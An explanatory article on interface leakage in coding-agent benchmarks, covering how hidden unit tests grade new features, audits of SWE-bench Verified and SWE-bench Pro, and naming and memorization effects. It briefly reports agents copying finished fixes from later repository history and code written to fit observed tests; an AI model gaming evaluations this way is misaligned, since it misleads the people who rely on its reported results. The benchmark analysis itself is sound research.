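# Interface leakage when hidden unit tests grade newly written features

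## Why a hidden unit test needs the new code's interface

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder that holds a software project), edits its files and runs commands to complete a programming task on its own. Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, and AI developers train agents on similar tasks. The grader usually runs unit tests that the agent cannot see. This works fairly well for a bug in existing code. A new feature is harder to grade because the tests have to call code that does not exist yet, so somebody has to decide what that code is named, where it is located and how it is called before the agent starts. Interface leakage occurs when the task description reveals these decisions, so the agent no longer makes them itself.

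### How tests grade an agent's change

A unit test is a short program that runs a small piece of other code and checks the result. Art of Unit Testing (2011) adds that the test usually reaches that piece through a public interface, the names and parameters that other code is supposed to use. What counts as a "unit" varies, and Martin Fowler, who writes on software design, considers the term "very ill-defined".

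In ordinary work, one person writes both the code and its test. UCAR's *Unit Testing*, a guide from a US atmospheric research organisation, recommends that the developer who wrote the code also write its test, alongside the code or even before it. The names then match because the same developer chooses them and types them in both places. In the Artima interview *Test-Driven Development*, Fowler describes designing the interface itself this way, bit by bit. He would get `plus` working on a class for money before thinking about what `multiply` should look like. In a benchmark, however, a developer writes the test, and an agent that has never seen it writes the code.

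In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the test files. They ran each pull request's new tests before and after applying the rest of the change. Every task had to have at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails before the change and passes after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that nothing else broke. The filtering left 2,294 tasks, with a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task. The agent gets the issue text and the old code, and it gets credit only if all the tests pass. The reference solution is the human change without its tests.

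The tests stay hidden because an agent that can read them can write code to fit them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes such code as passing the observed tests but missing important cases. *Relic* (2026) gives the sensible rule that a benchmark may hide test instances but not requirements. If a specification asks for JSON and CSV support, the hidden tests can fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but not a YAML file. This rule is harder to apply to new features, because a unit test calls a new function by name, which makes the name a requirement even though no user asked for it.

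### Three designs and one test

Suppose a small Python library called `reports` has a class, `Report`, that holds column names and rows. A user asks for CSV export, CSV being the plain-text table format that spreadsheets read. A competent developer could build it in at least three ways:

- a method on the existing class, `report.to_csv()`
- a separate function, `export_csv(report)`, in a new file, `reports/export.py`
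- an exporter class, `CsvExporter`, which keeps settings such as the delimiter and has a method `write(report)`

The method is the easiest for users to find. The function keeps `Report` small, and the class pays off if people export many reports with the same settings. Say the maintainer chose the function and merged it with this test:

```python
from reports import Report
from reports.export import export_csv

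def test_csv_export():
    report = Report(columns=["city", "sales"], rows=[["Oslo", 3]])
    assert export_csv(report) == "city,sales\nOslo,3\n"
```

If three agents each build a different one of these designs and all produce correct CSV, the method and the exporter class still fail on the test's second line with an import error, because `reports/export.py` doesn't exist. The last line, the only one that checks the CSV, never runs. The agent that writes a function also fails if it chooses a different name, such as `write_csv`, or if its function saves a file where the maintainer's version returns text. If the maintainer had added this test to an older test file, every other test in that file would fail too, because Python could no longer load the file.

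A correct solution that the grading rejects is a false negative. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) say in *SWE-Bench Pro* that this kind of false negative is common in tasks that create or alter classes and methods. The maintainer is not at fault. As OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the tests in a pull request are written to validate one specific change, not as a neutral standard for all possible solutions.

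The same test can also produce the opposite error, a false positive, in which the grading accepts a wrong or incomplete solution. An exporter that joins the cells with commas passes, even though a cell containing "Oslo, Norway" would be split across two columns. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) documents a real case of each error. In one task, the tests required a particular way of storing a text description, and three patches that met the stated requirement failed until its makers loosened the tests. In another, a patch passed without making five of the required removals because the tests didn't check those five places.

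False negatives are harder to prove than false positives. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) note in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may still be correct, so someone has to judge it against an informally worded task.

The "fail" half of fail-to-pass is also weaker evidence when the feature is new. Before the change, the CSV test fails only because `export_csv` is missing, so the failure gives no information about behaviour. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls such cases "error2pass" and considers them unsuitable for benchmarks because they can understate what a model can do. Applied strictly, that advice would exclude every feature whose tests import a new name.

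### Why most bug fixes escape

Suppose instead that `export_csv` has been in the library for a year and someone reports the comma bug. The hidden test calls `export_csv` with "Oslo, Norway" in a cell and checks that the output has quotation marks around that value. An agent can pass by rewriting the joining code or by switching to Python's built-in `csv` module, because the function name the test calls is already in the repository. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that SWE-bench allows "creative freedom", and that is true of tasks like this one.

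Four reviewers checked 50 bugs sampled from *SWE-sweep* (2026), a set of bug-fixing tasks, to see whether any reasonable fix should pass their tests. All four approved the tests for 47 of the bugs, and at least three approved them for all 50. The sample came from the finished dataset, which had already been screened for overly specific tests, so the result is evidence that fair tests for bugs are attainable, but weaker evidence about tests taken straight from pull requests. SWE-bench contains far more bugs than feature requests, which make up only about 18–22% of it according to *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

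The exception is a fix that adds a new helper. The maintainer might fix the comma bug by writing a function `quote_cell` and testing it directly. An agent that repairs the bug inside `export_csv` then fails with the same import error as before. This happened with a task from the Python tool pylint in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the guide given to the screeners, warned them about new function names, variable names and error messages that appear only in the reference solution, and listed these among the most common problems.

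To estimate how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read all 500 Verified tasks and their tests. The models judged whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. In most of these, the tests depend on visible details such as the exact wording of a message. Only 39 were classed as severe, a category that covers private methods, internal state and new names the task never mentions, so on this measure missing names affect at most about 8% of the set.

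Among changes that do introduce new names, the share is much higher. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) counted the tasks in which either the new code or the new tests define a new name that the other uses. There were 44 of 142 tasks from FEA-Bench, 66 of 131 from SWE-bench Pro and 29 of 40 Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench. Even among these changes, many tests use only names that already exist. If the `reports` library already had a method `report.save(path)` that picks a format from the file ending, a test could call `report.save("sales.csv")`, and developers could use any of the three designs behind that method.

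### What a stated interface settles

Without such an entry point, the obvious solution is to tell the agent what the tests will call. An interface contract is the part of a task description that lists those names, signatures and error types. For example, this one-sentence contract answers seven questions about the interface: "`export_csv(report, delimiter=",")` in `reports/export.py` returns the CSV text as a string and raises `ValueError` if the report has no columns."

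| Design decision | What the contract fixes | Another sound choice |
|---|---|---|
| File location | A new file, `reports/export.py` | The file that already holds `Report` |
| Division into parts | One function | A method, or a class with several methods |
| Naming | `export_csv` | `to_csv`, `write_csv` |
| Parameters and defaults | A report and a delimiter, with a comma as default | An extra option to leave out the header row |
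| Return type | A string | Nothing, with the text going to a file |
| Where state lives | Nowhere; settings arrive with each call | In an exporter object that keeps the delimiter |
| How errors are reported | `ValueError` | An empty string, or a custom error type |

The agent still chooses the algorithm, private helper functions and internal data structures. It can build the CSV text by hand or use the `csv` module, and it can collect the rows in a list or process them one at a time. These choices are a small part of CSV export, but in a feature like a database query planner they would be most of the work. The same kind of contract can therefore reveal nearly everything interesting in one task and very little in another.

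Real contracts differ in how much they reveal. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* gives the example of a task that adds locale detection to Ansible, a tool for automating computer administration. The bare declaration gives a new file and a signature, `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)`. A fuller hint for the same task is thirteen times as long and names the exception to raise, the locales to prefer and the shell command to run. The exception is part of the interface, since calling code may have to catch it, but the shell command is an implementation detail. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tries to limit what the contract reveals by having an agent summarize where the code must live and how the tests reach it. The agent leaves out all expected outcomes and never sees the reference fix, "because a writer that has seen the fix leaks it". It does read the tests, though, so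 the summary still reveals whatever structure they depend on.

### Interface leakage and two other leaks

Interface leakage occurs when a task description reveals design decisions from the reference solution because it must state the interface that the hidden tests call. The description states these decisions openly, and they reach every agent equally. People easily confuse interface leakage with two other ways that parts of a solution reach an agent.

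Contamination, where a model has seen the solution in training, can mask false negatives, because a model that remembers the project can pass tests that a model reasoning from the task alone would fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it anyway, and its reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1.

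An agent can also recover the solution from the repository. For example, it may copy the finished feature from the project's later history, as Superconductor observed in its own benchmark. Removing the later history prevents this, and writing tasks from fresh private code prevents contamination. Neither measure reduces interface leakage, because the prompt contains the design decisions.

Some researchers would not count disclosing the interface as leakage. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* gives names, locations and signatures zero points for disclosing the solution because benchmarks publish this information to agents anyway. Its finding that such details carry no solution content therefore follows largely from its definition. Yet the paper also calls a new name "an unforced design choice of the reference author", which implies that disclosing the name gives the agent one of that author's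 choices. The disagreement is mostly about how much the interface reveals. The name `export_csv` alone reveals very little, but a contract listing forty classes and their methods reveals a good part of the architecture.

If benchmark designers withhold the interface, two of the three sound CSV designs fail. Stating it makes every agent write the same function in the same file, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have divided the work sensibly by itself. Higher scores after the names are added don't resolve this problem, since the gain may come from less guessing or from more help.

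*SWE-Proof* (2026) requires specifications that imply everything the hidden tests check but reveal nothing about the fix beyond the public issue. It reports that this is impossible for a minority of tasks. In one, a routine for evaluating classifiers could return a threshold above 1, even though probabilities cannot exceed 1, and the issue proposed capping the thresholds at 1. The maintainers fixed the problem differently, and the hidden tests check for their fix. An agent that follows the issue's suggestion fails, and the only way to warn it is to describe what the maintainers did.

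## SWE-bench Verified: tests that call functions the task never names

SWE-bench Verified gives the agent the original issue but not the interface. A user usually wrote the issue before anyone had built the fix, so it seldom names the functions that the fix would add. If the tests call one of those functions, the agent has to come up with the same name the maintainer chose.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it assembled the set. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and a single rating of 2 or 3 on either question removed the task. The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the tasks, and the whole screening removed 68.3%. However, a task could stay in the set if its tests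 were rated 1, which OpenAI's guide defined as covering most correct solutions but possibly missing some unusual ones. A task whose tests call a function it never names could therefore survive if each of its three screeners overlooked the missing name or thought other designs unusual.

### A diagram tool and a function called `get_annotation`

One task that remained was pylint-dev__pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task comes from a pylint issue titled *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. The user who opened it complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify the types of values in Python code. For a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to contain something like `a : String`.

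An agent's fix could read the type hint when pyreverse collects a class's attributes, or later, when pyreverse writes the diagram. The developer who fixed the issue moved the logic into reusable functions in a shared file, `utils.py`, including `get_annotation` and `infer_node`, and wrote unit tests for them. The hidden test file imports both functions in a single line, along with an older function, `get_visibility`. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail on that import.

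The import error also blocks the test that comes closest to checking what the user wanted. A version of pylint's *unittest_pyreverse_writer.py* from slightly after the merged change has a test that generates diagrams for a sample project and compares them line by line with stored copies. That test never calls `get_annotation`, but it can't run because it is in the same file as the failed import.

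Guessing the name would not be enough to pass. The tests pass `get_annotation` a node from the parsed program and read the `.name` attribute of the result, so a function that returns the label as plain text fails. For `a: str = None` the label has to be `Optional[str]`, although the user had suggested `String`. Two more tests replace `get_annotation` with a stand-in while checking `infer_node`, so they depend on `infer_node` calling `get_annotation`. To make this task fair, a contract would have to specify the file, both names, the type of object returned, the wording of the label and how the two functions connect, which amounts to most of the maintainer's design.

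### What OpenAI's audit found

In the six months to early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and published the audit in February 2026. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged.

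| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems | Minimum share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of functionality the task never mentions | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Any material fault | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The percentages in the second column do not apply to the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so this selection favors problems that have them. Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern when they used two language models to rate all 500 tasks. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

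The last column is a lower bound if the engineers judged correctly. Even if all 362 problems outside the audit were fair, the 49 problems with overly strict tests would make up about 10% of the set. The true share is probably higher, because the audit misses a strict test whenever o3 passes it by guessing or memorization.

Missing names account for only some of the 49, and OpenAI does not say how many. Olivia Watkins, a researcher there, called missing names a "pretty blatant example" of the fault in an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. The 26 problems in the second row need a different repair. In one, from the mathematics library SymPy, the merged change fixed three reported faults in an existing function, `nthroot_mod`, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fix that one and fail the tests for the other two. An interface contract would not have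 helped, because the function's name was already in the repository.

An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this, Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, below the 16.4% that follows from OpenAI's count. They had tried to judge strictly, so leniency is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's six engineers per problem may have found faults that a smaller review misses.

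Both reviews rely on people's opinions about which solutions should pass. Aggarwal and Hu also tested this by running code. They had a language model loosen the suspect requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Weaker tests let more patches pass in any case. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% also covers every kind of strictness, including exact messages and return values, and some of those patches may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. The result is good evidence that strict tests reject many correct solutions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing names.

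OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### When a model remembers the name

Some models pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 passed django__django-14725, whose tests require the unstated parameter `edit_only`. The task concerns model formsets, which are groups of web forms that each edit one database record. In *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham pointed out that developers had no reliable way to let visitors edit existing records without also letting them add new ones. He asked for an "edit only" view but named no parameter.

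In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", observed that the repository was a development version of 4.1, and concluded that the code might date from just before the parameter was introduced. It then wrote the parameter. The model was recalling a change that Django's maintainers made later, which it could not have learned from the files it was given.

`edit_only` is the obvious way to turn Graham's phrase into Python, and a volunteer on the same ticket proposed an `edit_only` mode two years before the final patch. Watkins's claim that the test would be "pretty impossible to pass without this contamination knowledge" is therefore too strong as far as the name goes, and the evidence for recall is the model's written reasoning, not the pass itself. The rest of the interface was harder to guess. The contributor added the argument to `modelformset_factory`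 after a reviewer suggested it, and later to `inlineformset_factory`, and the agent is not shown that discussion.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 it traced to memorization, so the comparison shows only how large the effect of memorization could be. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems without luck or memorization, the highest score possible without either would be roughly 83.6%.

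OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more widely. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or their reference solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a fix from little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used a second model to check that it had not revealed too much. The published examples concern changes to existing functions. They show that the models had seen the material, but not that they recalled a missing name in any other task.

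Aggarwal and Hu suggest that an agent could guess the missing name, infer it from the repository or recall it from training. They propose asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different dates, but they leave that experiment to future work. Without it, a pass on such a task could mean that the agent read the code skilfully or that it remembered the project well.

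This distorts comparisons between models. Two equally capable models can score differently because one trained on more of Django's later history, and Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. If the task stated the function's name, both models would have it and this advantage would disappear. The distortion also makes the score a worse predictor of how an agent will do on a company's private code, where the model has no memorized release notes to draw on. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who worked on the original benchmark, told Latent Space that at current score levels the benchmark had started to measure whether agents "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

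### Could a good engineer infer the name?

A defender of these tasks could argue that engineers are supposed to read the surrounding code and name things accordingly, so an agent that picks a different name has missed a clue. Brand and Denain similarly write that their error estimate would fall towards 5% if reviewers relied more on a project's conventions.

Without a project to imitate, people rarely agree on names. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) estimated the chance that two developers choose the same name by squaring the share who chose each name and adding the squares. Suppose half would call the CSV function `to_csv`, 30% `export_csv` and 20% `write_csv`. The chance of a match is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The median chance for real answers was much lower, at 6.9% in that study, 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and 6.0% in *Reproducing,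 Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024).

An agent can beat those odds by always choosing the most popular name, since its chance of a match then equals the share of people who chose that name. In the 2024 experiments, this share ranged from 6% to 45%, depending on what people had to name. But participants were mostly naming variables from short scenarios, and an existing codebase ought to narrow the choice.

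Sometimes the existing code narrows the choice to a single name. pylint's *utils.py* contains a class that walks through a parsed program and, for each kind of node, looks for a method called `visit_` followed by the node's class name in lower case. A developer who wants to handle a new kind of node has to follow this pattern, or the method will never run. A consistent set of names can narrow the choice nearly as much. If a `Report` class already had `to_json` and `to_xml`, most developers would add `to_csv`, and a hidden test could reasonably call it.

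The case for `get_annotation` is much weaker. The same file already had `get_visibility` and `get_default_options`, which makes the prefix `get_` a sensible guess. But the user had written about "type hints", so `get_type_hint` would fit the pattern equally well. A developer also couldn't infer from the pattern that the fix needs a separate function in that file.

After the maintainers merged the Django change, Matthias Kestenholz commented on Graham's ticket that `can_add=True` might be better than `edit_only=False`, because Django already had parameters beginning with `can_`. An engineer who followed that convention would have failed the hidden tests.

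Agents can supply some details that a task never states. Aggarwal and Hu's judges, who could not see the repositories, flagged four of the 94 tasks that human screeners had cleared and nearly all the top submissions solved. The tests for those four required details such as a particular order or an exact error message, and most agents produced them anyway, whether from convention, habit or memory. So some of the 23% of tasks that the judges flagged overall may be solvable by someone who reads the code carefully.

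Following a team's conventions is a skill, and Glaese said she would like future benchmarks to capture it. A hidden test that imports a function the task never names is a harsh way to grade it. A reviewer who dislikes a name can ask for another, just as Django's reviewers asked for `edit_only` to be moved. An agent that writes a working `get_type_hint` when the test imports a different name gets no such comment and scores the same as if it had written nothing.

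## SWE-bench Pro: writing the expected names into the task

Unlike SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro gives the agent the names that the hidden tests will call. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in 2025 as a harder successor. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of them, from 11 open-source projects, are public. It excludes changes of fewer than 10 lines, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Changes of that size often add functions and classes that the tests call by name.

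### How a commit becomes a task

Each task starts from two consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project. The later one fixes a bug or adds a feature and comes with at least one fail-to-pass test. Commit messages rarely contain enough detail to serve as a task description. One read only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". A human writer expanded it into a full report, with steps to reproduce the failure and a requirement that the importer ignore unrecognized properties.

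The agent receives up to three texts, all written or edited by people:

- The problem statement describes the bug or feature in the style of a GitHub issue. Writers assemble it from the commit, the pull request and any existing issue.
- The requirements list further details that the solution must satisfy. Writers derive them from the tests and the reference solution. If a test looks for a particular error message in the log, for example, they add a requirement that gives the message word for word.
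- The interface gives the file path, inputs and outputs of public classes and functions. Writers include it only when the reference solution adds or changes some.

According to Deng and colleagues, a professional software engineer also reviews every task, clarifies the description and removes ambiguous tests. Nobody rewrites the remaining tests. Deng and colleagues added the interface so that a working feature doesn't fail because of a class name or file path.

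The paper's main text says the interface defines the names the tests expect, but its appendix says the interface covers every public class and function that the reference solution creates or modifies. The appendix's rule reveals more, because a reference solution can contain public code that no test calls.

Given the problem statement, requirements and interface, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they solved only 8.4% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false negatives, since agents with less guidance produce more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow range. False negatives probably explain a large part of the drop, but the experiment removed the requirements and the interface together, so it can't separate the effect of missing names from the effect of missing details about behaviour. It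 also can't show how much the extra text helped agents that would otherwise have written wrong code. The result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own statement that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone.

Users' requests to coding agents are usually shorter than benchmark task descriptions. In *RealSWE* (2026), real requests average 1,427 characters, while the averages for task descriptions in four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, range from 1,672 to 2,776.

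### A Google Books feature, line by line

One public task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to make a web page for every book. Its BookWorm service uses Amazon and a database called ISBNdb to fill in missing details about books. The task is to add Google Books as a fallback when Amazon has no result or the record has only a 13-digit ISBN. BookWorm should "stage" what it finds, meaning save it for a later import. The problem statement lists the fields to fill and specifies that zero or several matches should give no result.

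A developer with only this text would have to decide where to put the lookup code, how to divide it up and when to run it, but the eight requirements specify most of that.

| Requirement | What it decides | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The tuple `STAGED_SOURCES` includes `"google_books"` | The new source's label and where to register it | Almost nothing |
| Staging requests use a given web address with two options switched on | The address and its options | Timeouts and handling of failed requests |
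| When the importer supplements a record, it adds new source identifiers and keeps the old ones | How to treat a record that already has sources | How to merge the lists |
| `stage_from_google_books` in `scripts/affiliate_server.py` saves its results with `Batch.add_items` | The function, its file and the method that saves the data | The steps in between |
| The server tries Google only for 13-digit ISBNs that Amazon lacks, and only with both options on | When the fallback runs | Where the check goes in the existing code |
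| If Google returns several matches, the code logs a warning and stages nothing | How to treat ambiguous results | The wording of the warning |
| The staged record has at least ten named fields in Open Library's format | The content of the output | How to translate Google's data |
| `scripts/promise_batch_imports.py` uses `stage_bookworm_metadata` in place of Amazon-only code | Which function to call, and from where | How to adapt the surrounding code |

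The interface then lists four functions and two classes, all in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. Three of the functions divide up the lookup. `fetch_google_book` takes an ISBN and returns Google's raw response, `process_google_book` turns a response into an Open Library record, and `stage_from_google_books` fetches the data and adds it to the import batch. This division is sensible, partly because a test can give `process_google_book` a stored response without contacting Google, but a Google Books class in its own file would have been sensible too. The fourth function, `get_current_batch`, finds or creates the batch for either Amazon or Google, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the two sources should share that code.

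The classes reveal more of the design. `BaseLookupWorker` is a background worker that passes each item in a queue to a function. `AmazonLookupWorker` extends it and looks up as many as ten Amazon identifiers at once. The problem statement doesn't require either class, but the description answers what is probably the most interesting design question in the task, which is whether to reorganize the Amazon code around a shared base before adding a second source.

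The agent still has to write the query to Google, handle books with no author or page count, and connect the new lookup to the server. It also has to notice that `stage_from_google_books` must accept 10-digit ISBNs but `fetch_google_book` takes only 13-digit ones, so something has to convert them. The agent must also notice that the interface omits `stage_bookworm_metadata`, which appears in the requirements without a signature. "Fill in the blank" describes the architecture fairly accurately, but it understates the programming, which takes competence and careful reading.

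### Do the requirements prescribe the implementation?

Deng and colleagues write that the requirements specify expected behaviour without prescribing how to implement it, and that they never leak solutions. The Open Library requirements contain no code, so the claim holds in a narrow sense. But at least two of the eight lines prescribe implementation, since someone using the service can't tell whether it saved a record with `Batch.add_items` or whether the import script called `stage_bookworm_metadata`. A purely behavioural requirement would be that the Google record must appear among the staged imports.

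Other tasks were more explicit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the email service Tutanota that told the agent to update the try-catch block, which handles errors, around a particular decryption call. This gave the agent both the place and the method of the fix. The revised text specifies only which error the application must raise. The revision, by Scale AI and Reflection AI, applies a clearer rule that the description must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it.

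By that standard, 22 of the 731 tasks (3%) gave away solution or test details. The engineers who reviewed the set also rejected 26 other suspected leaks. These figures suggest that outright walkthroughs were uncommon, but they don't measure interface leakage. The revised benchmark still routinely includes new interfaces in its instructions, so the Open Library task could disclose both worker classes and still count as clean.

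### OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after an audit of the public tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 tasks that looked faulty. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the repository, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that nearby code makes obvious. A researcher made the final decision. This pipeline judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
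- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither count includes any faults those tasks may have. The engineers and the pipeline also assigned different fault types in roughly a quarter of cases, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown by type.

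The faults fall into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete feature can pass. Misleading prompts steer the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. Low coverage produces false positives, and the other three mostly produce false negatives. The Machine Herald (2026) reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found 8.5% false positives and 24.0% false negatives in its own audit.

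The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI's example of a misleading prompt also comes from Open Library. The task concerns the method `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, which writes one line of a book's table of contents as text. The prompt specifies the format down to the individual space. Its example line for "Chapter 1" has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that copies the example exactly will fail, even if the rest of its work is correct.

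### Why longer descriptions still don't match the tests

SWE-bench Pro added requirements to its task descriptions so that they would cover everything the tests check, but Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something the description never stated. In one, from the security scanner Vuls, the instruction said to use a folder's name when an application had no name of its own. Agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the reference solution removed the `.app` ending. The writer of a description has already seen the reference solution, so they can easily overlook a detail like this.

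Most of the repairs were short additions, such as an exact value, an ordering or a signature. The team checked the edits that followed from its audits by giving each revised instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The edit went into the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking the writer whether the text seems complete, but a single success doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass.

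Adding detail also creates a new risk, because when a writer copies a detail from the tests into the description, the two versions can disagree. The table of contents task has this fault, and interfaces can have it too. In a task from a repository called webclients, the interface declares that a function receives an `Element`, which is one part of a web page, but the test passes it a `Document`, which represents the whole page. Dan and colleagues found 15 contradictions between instructions and tests. When a detail is missing, an agent can look for clues in the existing code, but a wrong detail discourages it from looking.

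Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests check how the maintainer happened to write the code, since stating that would give the solution away.

An automated comparison also supports this. Aggarwal and Hu had the two language models that rated SWE-bench Verified rate the public Pro tasks too, counting everything in the requirements and interface as stated. The models still flagged 35% of the Pro tasks, compared with 23% of Verified. They classed 115 of the 258 flagged Pro tasks as severe. The models missed 10 of the 45 tasks that another team had already repaired for overly narrow tests. Their false alarm rate on Pro is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound.

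The fairest comparison is between the same tasks with and without the added text, which roughly tripled the scores. It removed many mismatches but left many others. The comparison with Verified doesn't show that stating the interface made grading worse, because Pro's larger changes give their tests more details to get wrong, and the Verified tasks had already passed a screening for unfair tests.

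### A test of the signature alone

A task description can't fix a test that checks too little. One public task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with only an invitation token and no email address. The developers who made the change edited existing tests to fit a function's new signature but added no new ones. Both relevant tests still supply an email address, so neither checks whether registration works without one.

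The task still meets the fail-to-pass rule because the edited tests fail with the old signature and pass with the new one. Pro's format puts changed signatures in the interface, so the description can give the agent the only new thing these tests check. An agent could copy the signature, leave the email requirement in place and pass. This is the weakest kind of feature task, because the tests check little beyond the disclosed interface.

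OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent pipeline did so in 4.1%. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks with insufficient tests and discarded 33 of them because their engineers did not write new tests. In one of these tasks, a new cache passed the tests even if it never stored anything.

### What the rise to 80.3% can mean

In eight months, the best reported score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% (GPT-5) to 80.3% (Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5), according to figures collected by R&D World (2026).

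The two ends of that range aren't directly comparable. The early scores came from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% without the cost cap, so looser limits alone could account for a sizeable part of the rise. The software around the model also affects scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* measured GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with a simple command-line setup and 54.7% with Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Deng and colleagues' leaderboard lists the same model at 59.1%. Some agents also copied finished fixes instead of writing their own.

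The faults in the tasks make the top score harder to interpret. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If the engineers in OpenAI's audit were right about 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests can explain up to about 69 of those. At least 36 more must have had a different main fault, such as a strict test or a missing requirement, so tasks with those faults can still be passed. With the pipeline's lower count of 200 broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of them.

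So the score doesn't measure the share of features that the model builds correctly, because some incomplete work passes and some correct work fails. A gap of a few points between two leading models could easily come from one of them guessing the maintainer's choices more often.

The rise is still good evidence of progress. The faults were in the tasks from the beginning, so they can't by themselves explain why later models pass so many more of them. Results on the repaired benchmark support this. Dan and colleagues kept 642 tasks, blocked the agents' access to outside websites and graded every change in a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The repaired descriptions include more of what the tests require, and the team removed 89 troublesome tasks. Even so, the best agents can now almost always make a multi-file change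 to a large codebase once someone has specified its interface and behaviour. The score is little evidence of what interface they would have designed themselves, because the description usually supplies one when a change adds public code.

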